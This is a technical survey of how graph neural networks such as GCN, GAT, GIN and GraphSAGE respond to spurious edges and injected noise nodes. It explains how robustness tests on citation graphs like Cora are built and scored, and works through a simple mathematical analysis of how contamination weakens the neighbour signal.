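# Robustness of graph neural networks to injected noise nodes and spurious edges, and how it is measured

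## How graph neural networks use their neighbours, and how noise gets in

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data made up of items and the links between them. To predict something about one item, the model combines that item's data with the data of the items linked to it. Its uses include detecting fraud in transaction networks and predicting protein functions (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*). Genuine links give the model useful evidence, but false links and fake items feed misleading data into its predictions. Robustness is how well the predictions hold up under such corruption.

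### A citation network as the example

In mathematical terms, the network is a graph, the items are its nodes and the links are its edges. In Cora, a standard test dataset, the 2,708 nodes are scientific papers and the 5,429 edges are citations between them. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) treat each citation as running in both directions. Every node has a feature vector, here a list of 1,433 numbers that records which words the paper contains. Every node also has a label, here one of seven classes that represent subject areas. Two nodes joined by an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is its number of neighbours.

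In node classification, a model predicts the node labels it has not seen. Kipf and Welling give the model all the edges and feature vectors but only 20 labels per class, or 140 labelled papers on Cora. They use another 500 papers for tuning and 1,000 for the final test. This setting is called transductive because the test papers are in the graph during training, with their labels hidden. In an inductive setting, the test nodes are new to the trained model.

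Two other citation networks, Citeseer and Pubmed, are usually used alongside Cora. Ogbn-arxiv, which is larger according to *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (2024), is also common.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features per node | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 4.0 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 2.8 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 4.5 |
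| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 128 | 13.8 |

The last column is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes. When this average is lower, a single fake neighbour makes up a larger share of a typical node's neighbourhood. If someone attaches one to a Cora paper with the average four neighbours, it makes up 20% of that paper's new neighbourhood. For an average paper in ogbn-arxiv, it makes up about 7%.

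### Message passing

A GNN works in layers. In each layer every node updates its vector by combining it with its neighbours' vectors, a step known as message passing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write the general form as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\left(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's original feature vector. After two layers, a common depth, a node's vector depends on everything up to two steps away. A final classifier turns that vector into a predicted label. Every node goes through the same learned weights, so anything that disturbs the weights can disturb predictions across the whole graph.

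The four models that recur in noise tests differ mainly in how they aggregate. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling uses the rule

$$H^{(k+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(k)} W^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $H$ stacks the vectors of all nodes, $W$ holds the learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes; $\tilde A$ is $A$ with an extra edge from each node to itself, and $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of the resulting degrees. The normalised adjacency matrix $\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$ gives neighbour $u$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$ in the update of $v$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's degree plus one. The resulting weighted sum is close to a plain average, and much of the theory treats it as one.

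GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, averages the neighbours separately and places the result next to the node's own vector:

$$h_v' = \sigma\left(W\,[\,h_v \,\|\, \text{mean}_{u\in N(v)} h_u\,]\right)$$

The double bar stands for joining two vectors end to end. GraphSAGE also samples a fixed number of neighbours at random instead of using them all, so a given update to a node with many neighbours may leave out a false one.

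The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues adds where the others average:

$$h_v' = \text{MLP}\left((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u\in N(v)} h_u\right)$$

MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed or learned number. An average preserves only the proportions of different kinds of neighbour, while a sum also preserves how many there are.

Finally, the graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, takes a weighted average with learned weights:

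$$h_v' = \sigma\left(\sum_{u} \alpha_{vu} W h_u\right), \qquad \alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{w}\exp(e_{vw})}$$

The sums run over the node and its neighbours, and the score $e_{vu}$ is a learned function of the two nodes' vectors. Since an exponential is always positive, GAT can make a neighbour's weight very small but never exactly zero.

### Why averaging over neighbours helps

Homophily is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, a ratio that *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines as

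$$h = \frac{|\{(u,v)\in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|}$$

with $E$ the set of edges and $y_u$ the label of node $u$. For Cora it is 0.81, according to Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*. So roughly four citations in five stay within a subject area.

The homophily ratio depends on the number of classes and how evenly nodes are spread across them, so *Graph Neural Convection-Diffusion with Heterophily* (2023) uses an adjusted version that subtracts a term for the matches expected from class sizes and node degrees alone. The ratio also describes only the graph as a whole. *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines a local ratio for each node, the share of its edges that lead to its own class, and notes that this varies widely within many real graphs. A node with a low local ratio has little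 margin for error even before noise is added.

High homophily makes averaging useful because the words of a single paper are patchy evidence of its subject. Two papers on the same topic may share few words, but the average over several such papers evens out the accidents. Ma and colleagues make this exact for a random graph with two classes, in which an edge joins two nodes of the same class with probability $a$ and two nodes of different classes with probability $b$. Features scatter randomly around a centre for each class. Averaging over $d$ neighbours shrinks the scatter by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which helps. It also mixes the classes and so pulls the two centres together, by a factor of $|a-b|/(a+b)$, which hurts. The first effect wins when

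$$d > \left(\frac{a+b}{a-b}\right)^2$$

If edges within a class are nine times as likely as edges across classes, the right-hand side is $100/64$, or about 1.56 (Ma and colleagues print 1.23), and two neighbours are enough. If $a$ equals $b$, no number of neighbours is enough. Edges added at random are placed regardless of class, so they move a graph towards the case where $a$ equals $b$.

Averaging can work without homophily, as long as nodes of one class have similar neighbourhoods and these differ from the neighbourhoods of other classes. Ma and colleagues give the example of a graph in which every blue node has feature 0, every orange node has feature 1, and edges run only between the colours, so homophily is zero. After one round of averaging, every blue node has the value 1 and every orange node the value 0, and a classifier can still separate them perfectly. Random neighbours make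 the classes' neighbourhoods more alike, with or without homophily, because they give every class the same mixture.

### Spurious edges and noise nodes

False structure can enter a graph as spurious edges or noise nodes. A spurious edge joins two existing nodes that have no real relation. In a citation graph, for example, it might link a genetics paper to a neural networks paper that it never cited. A noise node is an added node that represents nothing real, such as an invented paper, usually with random words, a random subject and random citations.

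*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) formally defines node injection as adding new nodes, with their own features and labels, and edges that connect them to each other or to original nodes. The edges between original nodes do not change. Node injection is often a more realistic threat than changing those edges, because creating fake profiles on a social network takes far less access than altering friendships between real members.

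The two kinds of noise also differ in the messages they send. A spurious edge carries the vector of a genuine paper, which is plausible but in the wrong place, while a noise node may send a vector that resembles no paper at all, which gives a model something to detect. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* that each attention unit in the original GAT ranks all nodes in one fixed order, whichever node is receiving the messages. This may be enough to rank odd-looking noise nodes last for every receiver, but handling a spurious edge would require ranking a genetics paper high for other genetics papers and low for the rest, which a fixed order can't do. Their revised model, GATv2, changes the order of operations so that the ranking can depend on the receiver.

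### One noise node, worked by hand

Suppose a model represents each paper by one number, high for neural networks and low for genetics, and classifies a paper as neural networks if the average of its neighbours' numbers exceeds 0.5. A neural-network paper has three neighbours with the values 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Their average is 0.8, so the model classifies the paper correctly.

Now attach one noise node with value $x$. The average becomes

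$$\frac{1.0+0.8+0.6+x}{4} = 0.6 + \frac{x}{4}$$

The average falls to 0.6 with $x=0$, and the prediction stays correct, but with $x=-1$ it falls to 0.35 and the prediction is wrong. One noise node changes an average $m$ over $n$ neighbours by $(x-m)/(n+1)$, so the average changes less when a node has more neighbours. If the paper had 30 neighbours with the same average of 0.8, the noise node with $x=-1$ would lower the average to 0.74.

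A noise node has a different effect under other aggregation rules. With a sum, as in GIN, a noise node with value $x$ changes the result from 2.4 to $2.4+x$. A value of zero therefore leaves the sum unchanged, although it would move an average toward zero. With attention, the result is $(1-\alpha)\,0.8+\alpha x$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the noise node. For $\alpha=0.05$ and $x=-1$, this gives 0.71.

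GCN gives less weight to neighbours with more edges, so a noise node with few edges can get more weight than a genuine neighbour. The paper now has four neighbours. A noise node with no other edge gets weight $1/\sqrt{5\times 2}\approx 0.32$, while a genuine neighbour with four edges gets $1/\sqrt{5\times 5}=0.2$. A noise node with nine edges gets only about 0.14, but it reaches nine nodes instead of one.

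### What each random part can do

A noise node's features, label and choice of neighbours are all random. Each affects the graph neural network through a different mechanism, and a tester can unknowingly design a test in which some of them have no effect.

A noise node's features reach an original node when a chain of edges connects the two and has no more steps than the model has layers. For example, a noise node connected only to other noise nodes can still reach an original paper in two layers if one of those nodes has an edge to that paper. A noise node with edges to several original papers also passes information between them. It collects their vectors in the first layer and passes the mixture on in the second, so two unrelated papers that share a fake neighbour exchange data, even when the noise node's own features are all zero.

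A noise node's features affect any original node within reach, during both training and testing. The scale of these features matters as much as their randomness, as the values of $x$ above illustrate.

The label is another matter, because no label appears anywhere in the message-passing formula. Labels enter through the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, which Kipf and Welling compute over labelled training nodes only:

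$$L = -\sum_{v\in \text{labelled}}\ \sum_{c} Y_{vc}\ln Z_{vc}$$

$Y_{vc}$ is 1 if $v$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that the model assigns to that class. A random label on a noise node outside the training set therefore has no effect on the model, though it can distort the score if the tester counts noise nodes among the test nodes. If the noise node is in the training set, training adjusts the shared weights to fit a meaningless label. This can change predictions for papers with no path to the noise node, even if the noise node has no edges.

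### When the noise arrives, and who chooses it

In the poisoning setting, the model trains on the noisy graph, while in the evasion setting it trains on the clean graph and the noise is added only at test time, after the weights are fixed. Random labels can therefore cause harm only under poisoning. Evasion fits most naturally with inductive tests, where new nodes arrive after training anyway. On a transductive dataset such as Cora, the tester has to train on the full clean graph, freeze the weights, add the noise and predict again.

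Poisoning attacks are the more damaging kind, according to *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), but that ranking is for deliberate attacks and may not hold for random noise. Training on a noisy graph can distort a model's weights, but it can also let the model adapt in ways that training on clean data does not, for instance by learning to give little attention to vectors that look like noise.

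Noise can also be either random or chosen by an adversary. Abbahaddou (2026), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, uses "robustness" for resilience to either kind, while *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) tests randomly added edges and adversarial attacks in separate experiments, which is the safer approach. Sun and colleagues compare a "dummy" attacker, who draws the links and labels of two fake nodes at random, with a "smart" attacker, who chooses them by solving an optimisation problem. The smart attacker tries to make the retrained model misclassify as many unlabelled nodes as possible, using at most a set number of edges. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) also distinguishes attackers by whether they target one node or overall accuracy, and by whether they know the whole model or see only its predictions.

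A test with random noise estimates the average damage over many draws, while an attacker looks for the largest damage possible within the same budget. This maximum is at least as large as the average and may be far larger. In the worked example, an attacker would give the fake node a strongly negative value and attach it to papers that have few neighbours and averages just above 0.5, a combination that a random draw would produce only by chance.

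## How noise tests are built and scored

Testing a model with random noise requires deciding how much noise to add, where the added edges go, what the noise nodes look like, whether the model trains on the noisy graph, and how many random draws to average. Papers make these choices differently, so a five-point loss in one may reflect far more noise than the same loss in another. Comparing their results requires a common scale for the amount of noise.

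### A common scale

Testers usually report spurious edges as an edge-noise ratio $p$, the number of spurious edges divided by the number of original edges. For noise nodes they report an inflation ratio $r$, the number of noise nodes divided by the number of original nodes. The two ratios can't be converted directly into each other, because the number of edges per noise node varies, but both can be converted into the contamination fraction $f$, the expected share of an original node's neighbours that come from added noise.

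Suppose a graph has $n$ nodes and $m$ edges. Every edge has two ends, and each end fills one neighbour slot at a node, so the mean degree is $d = 2m/n$. Adding $pm$ spurious edges fills $2pm$ new slots, all of them at original nodes. Each original node therefore gains $2pm/n = pd$ neighbours on average, and

$$f = \frac{pd}{d+pd} = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

The mean degree cancels, so $p = 0.5$ gives an $f$ of one third on any graph.

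Now add $rn$ noise nodes instead, and attach each to $k$ original nodes. This creates $rnk$ edges, but only one end of each is at an original node. An original node gains $rk$ neighbours on average, and

$$f = \frac{rk}{d+rk}$$

If a tester matches the two methods by the number of edges added, then $rnk = pm$, which gives $rk = pm/n = pd/2$. The spurious edges therefore give the original nodes twice as many false neighbours as the noise nodes do.

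Cora has 5,278 edges in the count of Goel and Kanniainen (2026), in *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, slightly fewer than the 5,429 citations usually quoted, probably because the larger figure includes duplicates. That makes $d$ about 3.9. With $k = 4$, so that a noise node has about as many edges as a real paper, the formula gives:

| Inflation ratio $r$ | Edges the noise nodes add | $f$ | Spurious edges needed for the same $f$ |
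|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,084 | 9% | 542 |
| 0.5 | 5,416 | 34% | 2,708 |
| 1 | 10,832 | 51% | 5,416 |

Because $f$ is an average, it can mislead at low noise levels. With $r = 0.1$ and $k = 4$, a paper gains 0.4 noise neighbours on average, but if the noise nodes choose their neighbours uniformly, about 67% of papers gain none. If a paper with one genuine neighbour gains one noise neighbour, half its neighbours are false. In a two-layer model, noise also reaches a paper through its neighbours. For a paper with four genuine neighbours, the chance that a noise node is attached to it or to one of them is about 86%.

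The fraction also does not account for the unequal weights that GCN and GAT give to neighbours. It measures how much noise reaches a node, but the accuracy lost at a given $f$ depends on the model and the data.

Attack budgets can be expressed on the same scale. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) reports results for attacks that change up to 5% of all edges after training, and for attacks on a single node that change as many edges as the node has. An attacker who uses the whole single-node budget to add edges doubles the target's number of neighbours, so $f$ is 50% for that node even if the average over the graph is close to zero.

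### Where the false edges go

The simplest way to add spurious edges is to join pairs of unconnected nodes chosen uniformly at random. In a large graph, most such pairs are far apart, which may be unrealistic if real errors tend to join nodes that are already close. *How Robust Are Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noise?* (Fox and Rajamanickam, 2019) therefore compares uniform sampling with sampling limited to nodes within two or three steps of each other.

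Their graph is artificial, with 333 identical house-shaped groups attached to a ring of 999 nodes. A node's label is its structural position. Its only feature is its degree, which they recompute after adding edges, so each spurious edge corrupts the features of two nodes as well as their neighbourhoods. On Cora, the same edge would leave the word features intact, so the two tests can differ in severity even with the same $p$ and $f$.

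On a citation graph, a distance limit would probably make the noise milder. Two papers with a common neighbour often share a subject, so a spurious edge between them may well join papers of the same class. Zhang and Pei (2021), in *A Comparative Study on Robust Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noises*, separate local, community and global noise because the designers of earlier defences had each tested against different noise, which made the defences hard to compare.

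Another option is rewiring, which replaces the edges A–B and C–D with A–C and B–D, so every node keeps its degree. False neighbours replace genuine ones, and $f$ is roughly the share of edges rewired. In *The impact of Graph Neural Network task types*, Rullens (2024) found that, with a GCN, removing edges hurt graph classification (predicting one label for a whole graph) more than node classification, while rewiring hurt node classification more. Rullens used a different dataset for each task, so the result is limited evidence about the tasks in general, but it shows that results for one kind of structural noise can't be assumed to hold for another.

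*ConflictGuide* (2026) uses a variant that replaces 30% of the evaluated nodes' incoming messages with messages from non-neighbours, drawn at random from a degree-matched pool. This sets $f$ at 30% and keeps neighbourhood size constant, so a drop in accuracy reflects both the loss of genuine messages and the arrival of false ones.

### What the noise nodes look like

The tester must also choose features for noise nodes. Sun and colleagues give each fake node the average feature vector of the original nodes plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, to make the fake nodes inconspicuous. In binary word data like Cora's, a feature column has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the added noise has at least twice the natural spread. Copying the features of a randomly chosen real node would disguise a fake node better.

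*Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes* (2018) includes a baseline that gives fake nodes random features and random links to real nodes. For its proposed attacks, the paper uses a classifier's score to check whether the fake features resemble real ones. Tests with random noise would benefit from the same check, because a model that withstands features unlike any in the dataset may still do badly with plausible ones.

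The number of neighbours per noise node matters as much as the number of noise nodes. Sun and colleagues give their fake nodes an edge budget of $r$ times the number of original nodes times the mean degree. This makes $k$ about equal to $d$, so $f$ is about $r/(1+r)$. At $r = 0.10$, their random attacker uses about 5% of the budget on edges between fake nodes, which fill no slots at original nodes. In *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* (2020), each fake node has a single edge. On Cora, with $r = 0.1$, $f$ is 2.5% with one edge per noise node and 9% with four.

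Sun and colleagues stop at $r = 0.10$ because they believe that people would easily notice more fake nodes. That limit is sensible for an attacker who needs to hide, but the reason for it doesn't apply to a test of random noise, where nothing has to go unnoticed.

They also point out that if the budget has fewer edges than fake nodes, some fake nodes stay isolated and don't affect predictions. This holds only if the isolated nodes are not used in training, so a tester has to state whether noise nodes join the training set and how their labels are drawn.

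### Training, repeats and the nodes that count

Goel and Kanniainen train their models on the noisy graph (poisoning). They choose the settings of their own method on the clean graph and keep them fixed at every noise level. Choosing them again at each level would instead measure how well the method does when its user knows how noisy the graph is. *ConflictGuide* trains its models on the clean graph (evasion).

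Both settings need repeated runs, because the result depends on the noise draw, the choice of labelled nodes and the model's random starting weights. Fox and Rajamanickam ran 50 trials per setting. They also trained separate models on two noisy graphs drawn by the same rule and tested both models on one of the graphs. Depending on the noise level and sampling rule, the model trained on the other graph did up to 12% better or 14% worse, in relative terms, than the model trained on the test graph.

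Five runs are more common. For a plain GCN on Cora, Goel and Kanniainen report a standard deviation across five seeds of 0.7 points on the clean graph and 1.7 points at $p = 0.5$. The standard error of the average at $p = 0.5$ is $1.7/\sqrt5$, or about 0.8 points, so a one-point gap between two models could easily be chance. They give every model the same noisy graphs, which helps because an unlucky draw affects all the models.

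Noise nodes should not count in the score. Their labels are random, so no model can predict them better than chance. Suppose a model classifies 80% of Cora's test papers correctly and the noise does it no harm at all. If the tester sets $r = 1$ and includes noise nodes in the test set in the same proportion, with seven equally likely labels, the expected score is

$$\frac{0.80 + 1/7}{2} \approx 0.47$$

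This looks like a 33-point loss, although every prediction for a real paper is unchanged. The tester also has to keep the original split into training, tuning and test nodes, because a new random split of the doubled graph would fill about half of the labelled places with noise nodes.

### The scores

The plainest score is accuracy under noise, the share of original test nodes that the model classifies correctly on the noisy graph. The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under noise, and the relative drop divides that difference by clean accuracy. These can rank two models in opposite orders, as with the following invented numbers:

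| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 11% |
| B | 60% | 52% | 8 points | 13% |

B is more robust by absolute drop and A by relative drop. A is the better choice for a noisy graph because it is 28 points more accurate there. Real models can have very different drops but nearly the same accuracy under noise. In Goel and Kanniainen's tests on Cora, one repaired version of GAT falls only from 67.8% to 67.6% at $p = 0.9$, while plain GCN falls from 79.9% to 67.9%.

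Relative drops can understate the damage from noise when guessing already gives a high score. *AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports the relative change in ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5, so a model that falls from 0.75 to 0.70 loses a fifth of its advantage over guessing, even though the relative drop is under 7%.

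Measuring accuracy at many noise levels shows where it starts to fall. *Topologically-Stabilized Graph Neural Networks* (2025) tests graph classifiers at only one level, with changes to 5% of edges, and reports no loss of accuracy for its method on one dataset. Even if all the changes were additions, $f$ would be below 5%, so the result doesn't show how much noise it would take to lower accuracy.

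The area under that curve, divided by the width of the noise range, is the average accuracy over the range. Unlike a drop in accuracy, it takes low clean accuracy into account. It also depends on where the range ends. If two curves cross, the model with the higher average up to $p = 0.3$ may have the lower average up to $p = 0.9$. Some of the flattening in a curve plotted against $p$ may come from the choice of axis alone, because going from $p = 0$ to $0.5$ raises $f$ by 33 percentage points, while going from $0.5$ to $1$ raises it by only 17.

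Averages over several kinds of noise or attack have a similar problem, since they depend on the mix. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) summarises the models' accuracies under each attack with a plain average, an average of the three highest and a weighted average. The average of the three highest helps someone who can choose among the best defences, but it doesn't show how an ordinary model performs.

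Other scores use the model's output before it becomes a label. Brown (2024), in *Stability of Graph Neural Network*, measures the change in output divided by the size of the perturbation:

$$\frac{\lVert g(S)-g(S_p)\rVert}{\lVert S-S_p\rVert}$$

Here $S$ and $S_p$ are matrices that represent the clean and noisy graphs, and $g$ is the trained model's output. The score needs no labels and detects changes too small to alter a prediction, but it doesn't distinguish them from changes that do. In a two-class problem, a fall in the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.60 changes the output a lot but leaves the prediction correct, while a much smaller fall from 0.51 to 0.49 makes it wrong.

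Dividing by the size of the perturbation makes perturbations of different sizes comparable, but it can make a model look more robust to large ones than it is. In Brown's experiments, cutting all the edges of a node scored as one of the mildest perturbations, partly because it changes the matrix so much. *ConflictGuide* reports negative log-likelihood alongside accuracy. This is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class, and it does show whether a change makes the predictions better or worse.

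Attack success rate is the share of targeted nodes for which an attack achieves its aim, such as any wrong label or one particular wrong label. *Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes* uses it for targeted attacks and uses accuracy for untargeted ones. The definition must specify whether nodes that the model already misclassified count as successes. Sun and colleagues guide their attack with a signal that counts every misclassified validation node. Under that definition, an attack that does nothing has a success rate above zero whenever the clean model makes errors. Counting only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack avoids this.

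### Why a model that ignores edges belongs in the test

An ordinary neural network (MLP) that classifies each node from its own features ignores edges, so adding spurious ones doesn't change its accuracy. Suppose such a model scores 58% in the invented example. Its absolute and relative drops are both zero, smaller than those of A and B, even though A is 22 points more accurate under noise. B, at 52%, would do better without the graph.

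A GNN can come close to this behaviour if it relies mainly on each node's own features. *Stacked Graph Filter* (2020) compares two versions of APPNP, a model that repeatedly averages over neighbours while mixing each node's own information back in, on graphs with randomly swapped edges. The version that gave a node's own features a high weight was much more robust than the one that gave them a low weight. With 90% of the edges swapped, the models that could adjust their reliance on the graph did at least as well as an MLP, which is about the best result to expect when nearly all the edges are false.

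Models can also fall below the baseline. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023), even the three most robust defences tested did worse than an MLP once attackers who knew the defences could change enough edges. These models would still look more robust than a GCN on a plot, so the plot also needs the MLP's line to show when a user would do better to discard the graph.

A flat curve is therefore evidence of robustness only if the model's clean accuracy is clearly above that of the edge-blind baseline. When noise nodes with random labels are added to the training set, the baseline's accuracy can fall too. Because the baseline doesn't use edges, its drop estimates the damage from the false training examples alone, and any further drop in a GNN's accuracy is probably due to the edges.

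### What recent tests cover

Put on the common scale, the tests differ widely:

| Test | Noise | Strongest level | Highest $f$ | Trained on | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Random noise nodes | $r = 0.10$ | about 9% | Noisy graph | 5 data splits |
| Fox and Rajamanickam | Spurious edges | $p = 0.5$ | 33% | Noisy graph | 50 trials |
| Goel and Kanniainen | Spurious edges, edge removal | $p = 0.9$ | 47% | Noisy graph | 5 seeds |
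| *ConflictGuide* | Replaced messages | 30% | 30% | Clean graph | 5 fixed noisy graphs |

In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, a larger recent benchmark, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluate twelve methods on 25 datasets for several kinds of reliability, including resistance to "structure noise". This noise consists only of edge removal, so the benchmark would have a zero in the $f$ column. After training on the clean graph, they freeze the model and delete 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the edges uniformly at random. On node-classification datasets, they score the result by accuracy and its absolute drop. A separate test adds Gaussian noise to the features of existing nodes.

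The tests use five seeds to vary the model's starting weights, but the deleted edges stay the same for each data split and noise level. The reported spread therefore mostly excludes variation from which edges are deleted.

Removing edges gives a node less evidence but no false evidence. In the earlier worked example, one noise node with value $-1$ made the prediction wrong. Deleting any one of the three genuine neighbours instead leaves an average between 0.7 and 0.9, so the prediction stays correct. Deleting edges uniformly at random also leaves the graph's expected homophily unchanged, while random additions usually lower it in a homophilous graph.

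Experiments that test both additions and deletions find that adding edges does more harm. On a protein network, Fu and colleagues found that a GCN lost 4.8% of its ROC-AUC when they added 5% more edges at random and 3.2% when they deleted 5%. Brown found the same pattern on Cora and suggests that this is partly because random deletions tend to hit nodes with many edges, which are less affected by losing one, while random additions are as likely to hit nodes with few edges as nodes with many.

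The benchmark of Guo and colleagues thus does not test spurious edges, noise nodes, or training on a corrupted graph. They also explicitly exclude attacks tailored to a defence. All twelve methods use the edges, two of them alone and the other ten in combination with features. Without a model that ignores the edges for comparison, even the edge-removal results are hard to interpret. GAT loses only 1.5 points on average when half the edges are removed, which might mean that it copes well with missing edges, or that the text features were good enough that it made little use of the edges.

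## What mathematical analysis predicts

If a GNN layer is treated as a plain average over neighbours, a short calculation gives the expected harm from spurious edges and noise nodes as a single factor, which depends on how many neighbours are false and how widely their features scatter. Published theorems cover richer models, but each leaves out something that real GNNs have.

### A random graph with known classes

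Most of the theory uses the contextual stochastic block model, a recipe for random graphs with known classes. The two-class graph of Ma and colleagues is an example. In the symmetric form of *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models* (2023), each node belongs to class $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Its feature, here a single number, comes from a normal distribution with mean $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, and with standard deviation $s$. As before, $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of an edge within a class and across classes. The expected homophily is therefore $h = a/(a+b)$, and

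$$2h-1 = \frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

This quantity is 1 when every edge stays within a class and 0 when edges ignore class.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) sets $a = 0.63\%$ and $b = 0.15\%$ for a graph of 1,000 nodes, so that a typical node has as many same-class and different-class edges as one in Cora. The examples below use the resulting homophily of about 0.81 and average degree of about 4.

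### What noise does to one average

Take a node of class $+1$ with $d$ genuine neighbours. As in the analysis of Ma and colleagues, their average has an expected value of $(2h-1)\mu$ and a scatter of $s/\sqrt d$. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the expected value divided by the scatter, is

$$R_0 = \frac{(2h-1)\,\mu\sqrt d}{s}$$

Now add noise until a fraction $f$ of the neighbours is false. Suppose the false neighbours' features average zero, halfway between the classes, and have $c$ times the normal variance. The node now has $d/(1-f)$ neighbours. The class signal shrinks to $(1-f)(2h-1)\mu$, and the variance of the average becomes

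$$\frac{(1-f)s^2+f c s^2}{d/(1-f)}$$

Dividing the new signal by the square root of this variance gives

$$R = R_0\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{(1-f)+fc}}$$

| Contamination $f$ | Factor for $c=0$ | Factor for $c=1$ | Factor for $c=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 33% | 1 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

When half the neighbours are false, the signal halves, but with $c=1$ the signal-to-noise ratio falls only to 0.71 of its original value because averaging over twice as many neighbours also reduces the noise. Noise with three times the normal standard deviation ($c=9$) causes the same drop at 10% contamination as ordinary noise does at 50%.

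When $c=0$, every noise node has the same neutral feature. The signal and scatter then shrink in proportion, so a classifier that uses only the sign of the average loses no accuracy.

For spurious edges, the false neighbours are real nodes drawn from both classes, so $c$ is 1. The same signal can also be derived from homophily, which falls to $(1-f)h+f/2$. Substituting this for $h$ in $2h-1$ gives $(1-f)(2h-1)$.

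If the average is roughly normal, the classifier's accuracy is $\Phi(R)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A clean ratio of 1.5 gives 93% accuracy, and noise at $f=0.5$ lowers this to 86% with $c=1$ and to 68% with $c=9$. A clean ratio of 3 gives 99.9%, and the same noise lowers it to 98% and 83%. Accuracy can therefore drop by very different amounts on two datasets even when the noise weakens the signal in both by the same factor.

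The formula leaves out the scatter that arises because a node can, by chance, have more or fewer neighbours of its own class than expected. This scatter matters when the features are clean. If $\mu=s$ and $h=0.81$, including it changes the factor at $f=0.5$ and $c=1$ from 0.71 to 0.67 for spurious edges. For noise nodes, the factor becomes 0.79 because their features contain no class differences to add to the scatter.

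### When a node would do better alone

A node's own feature has a signal-to-noise ratio of $\mu/s$. For $c=1$, the average over neighbours beats it only if

$$(1-f)\,d\,(2h-1)^2 > 1$$

With no noise, this is the condition of Ma and colleagues. With the Cora-like values, the left-hand side is about 1.5 on the clean graph and falls to 1 when about a third of the neighbours are false, which corresponds to an edge-noise ratio of about $p=0.5$. With $c=9$, it reaches 1 at only about 6% contamination. Once it drops below 1, a classifier that ignores the edges should beat one that uses only the neighbours' average. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate, so it could in principle learn to ignore the neighbours.

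Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, proved that one averaging step lets a trained linear classifier separate classes whose centres are closer together by a factor of roughly the square root of the average degree. They also showed that, in the evasion setting, a classifier trained on one random graph still works on another with different edge probabilities, because the best direction for separating the classes does not depend on those probabilities. However, when they added edges between nodes of different classes to real graphs at test time, averaging could do worse than using no graph.

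Their proof needs edge probabilities well above $(\ln n)^2/n$. For a graph of Cora's size, that means an average degree well above 60, while Cora's is about 4. *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* makes a similar assumption and attributes it mainly to the proof technique, so averaging may still work on sparser graphs, as it does on Cora.

Unequal degrees also complicate the analysis. *A Metadata-Driven Approach to Understand Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lets the expected degree vary from node to node and proves that averaging separates the classes among nodes above a degree threshold. The proof does not cover nodes with few edges, which are also the nodes a single false neighbour harms most.

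### Sums, and weights learned before the noise

A model that adds up its neighbours' features, as GIN does, keeps the full class signal of $d(2h-1)\mu$ when noise arrives. But the false neighbours add their own scatter, and the variance grows from $ds^2$ to

$$ds^2\,\frac{(1-f)+fc}{1-f}$$

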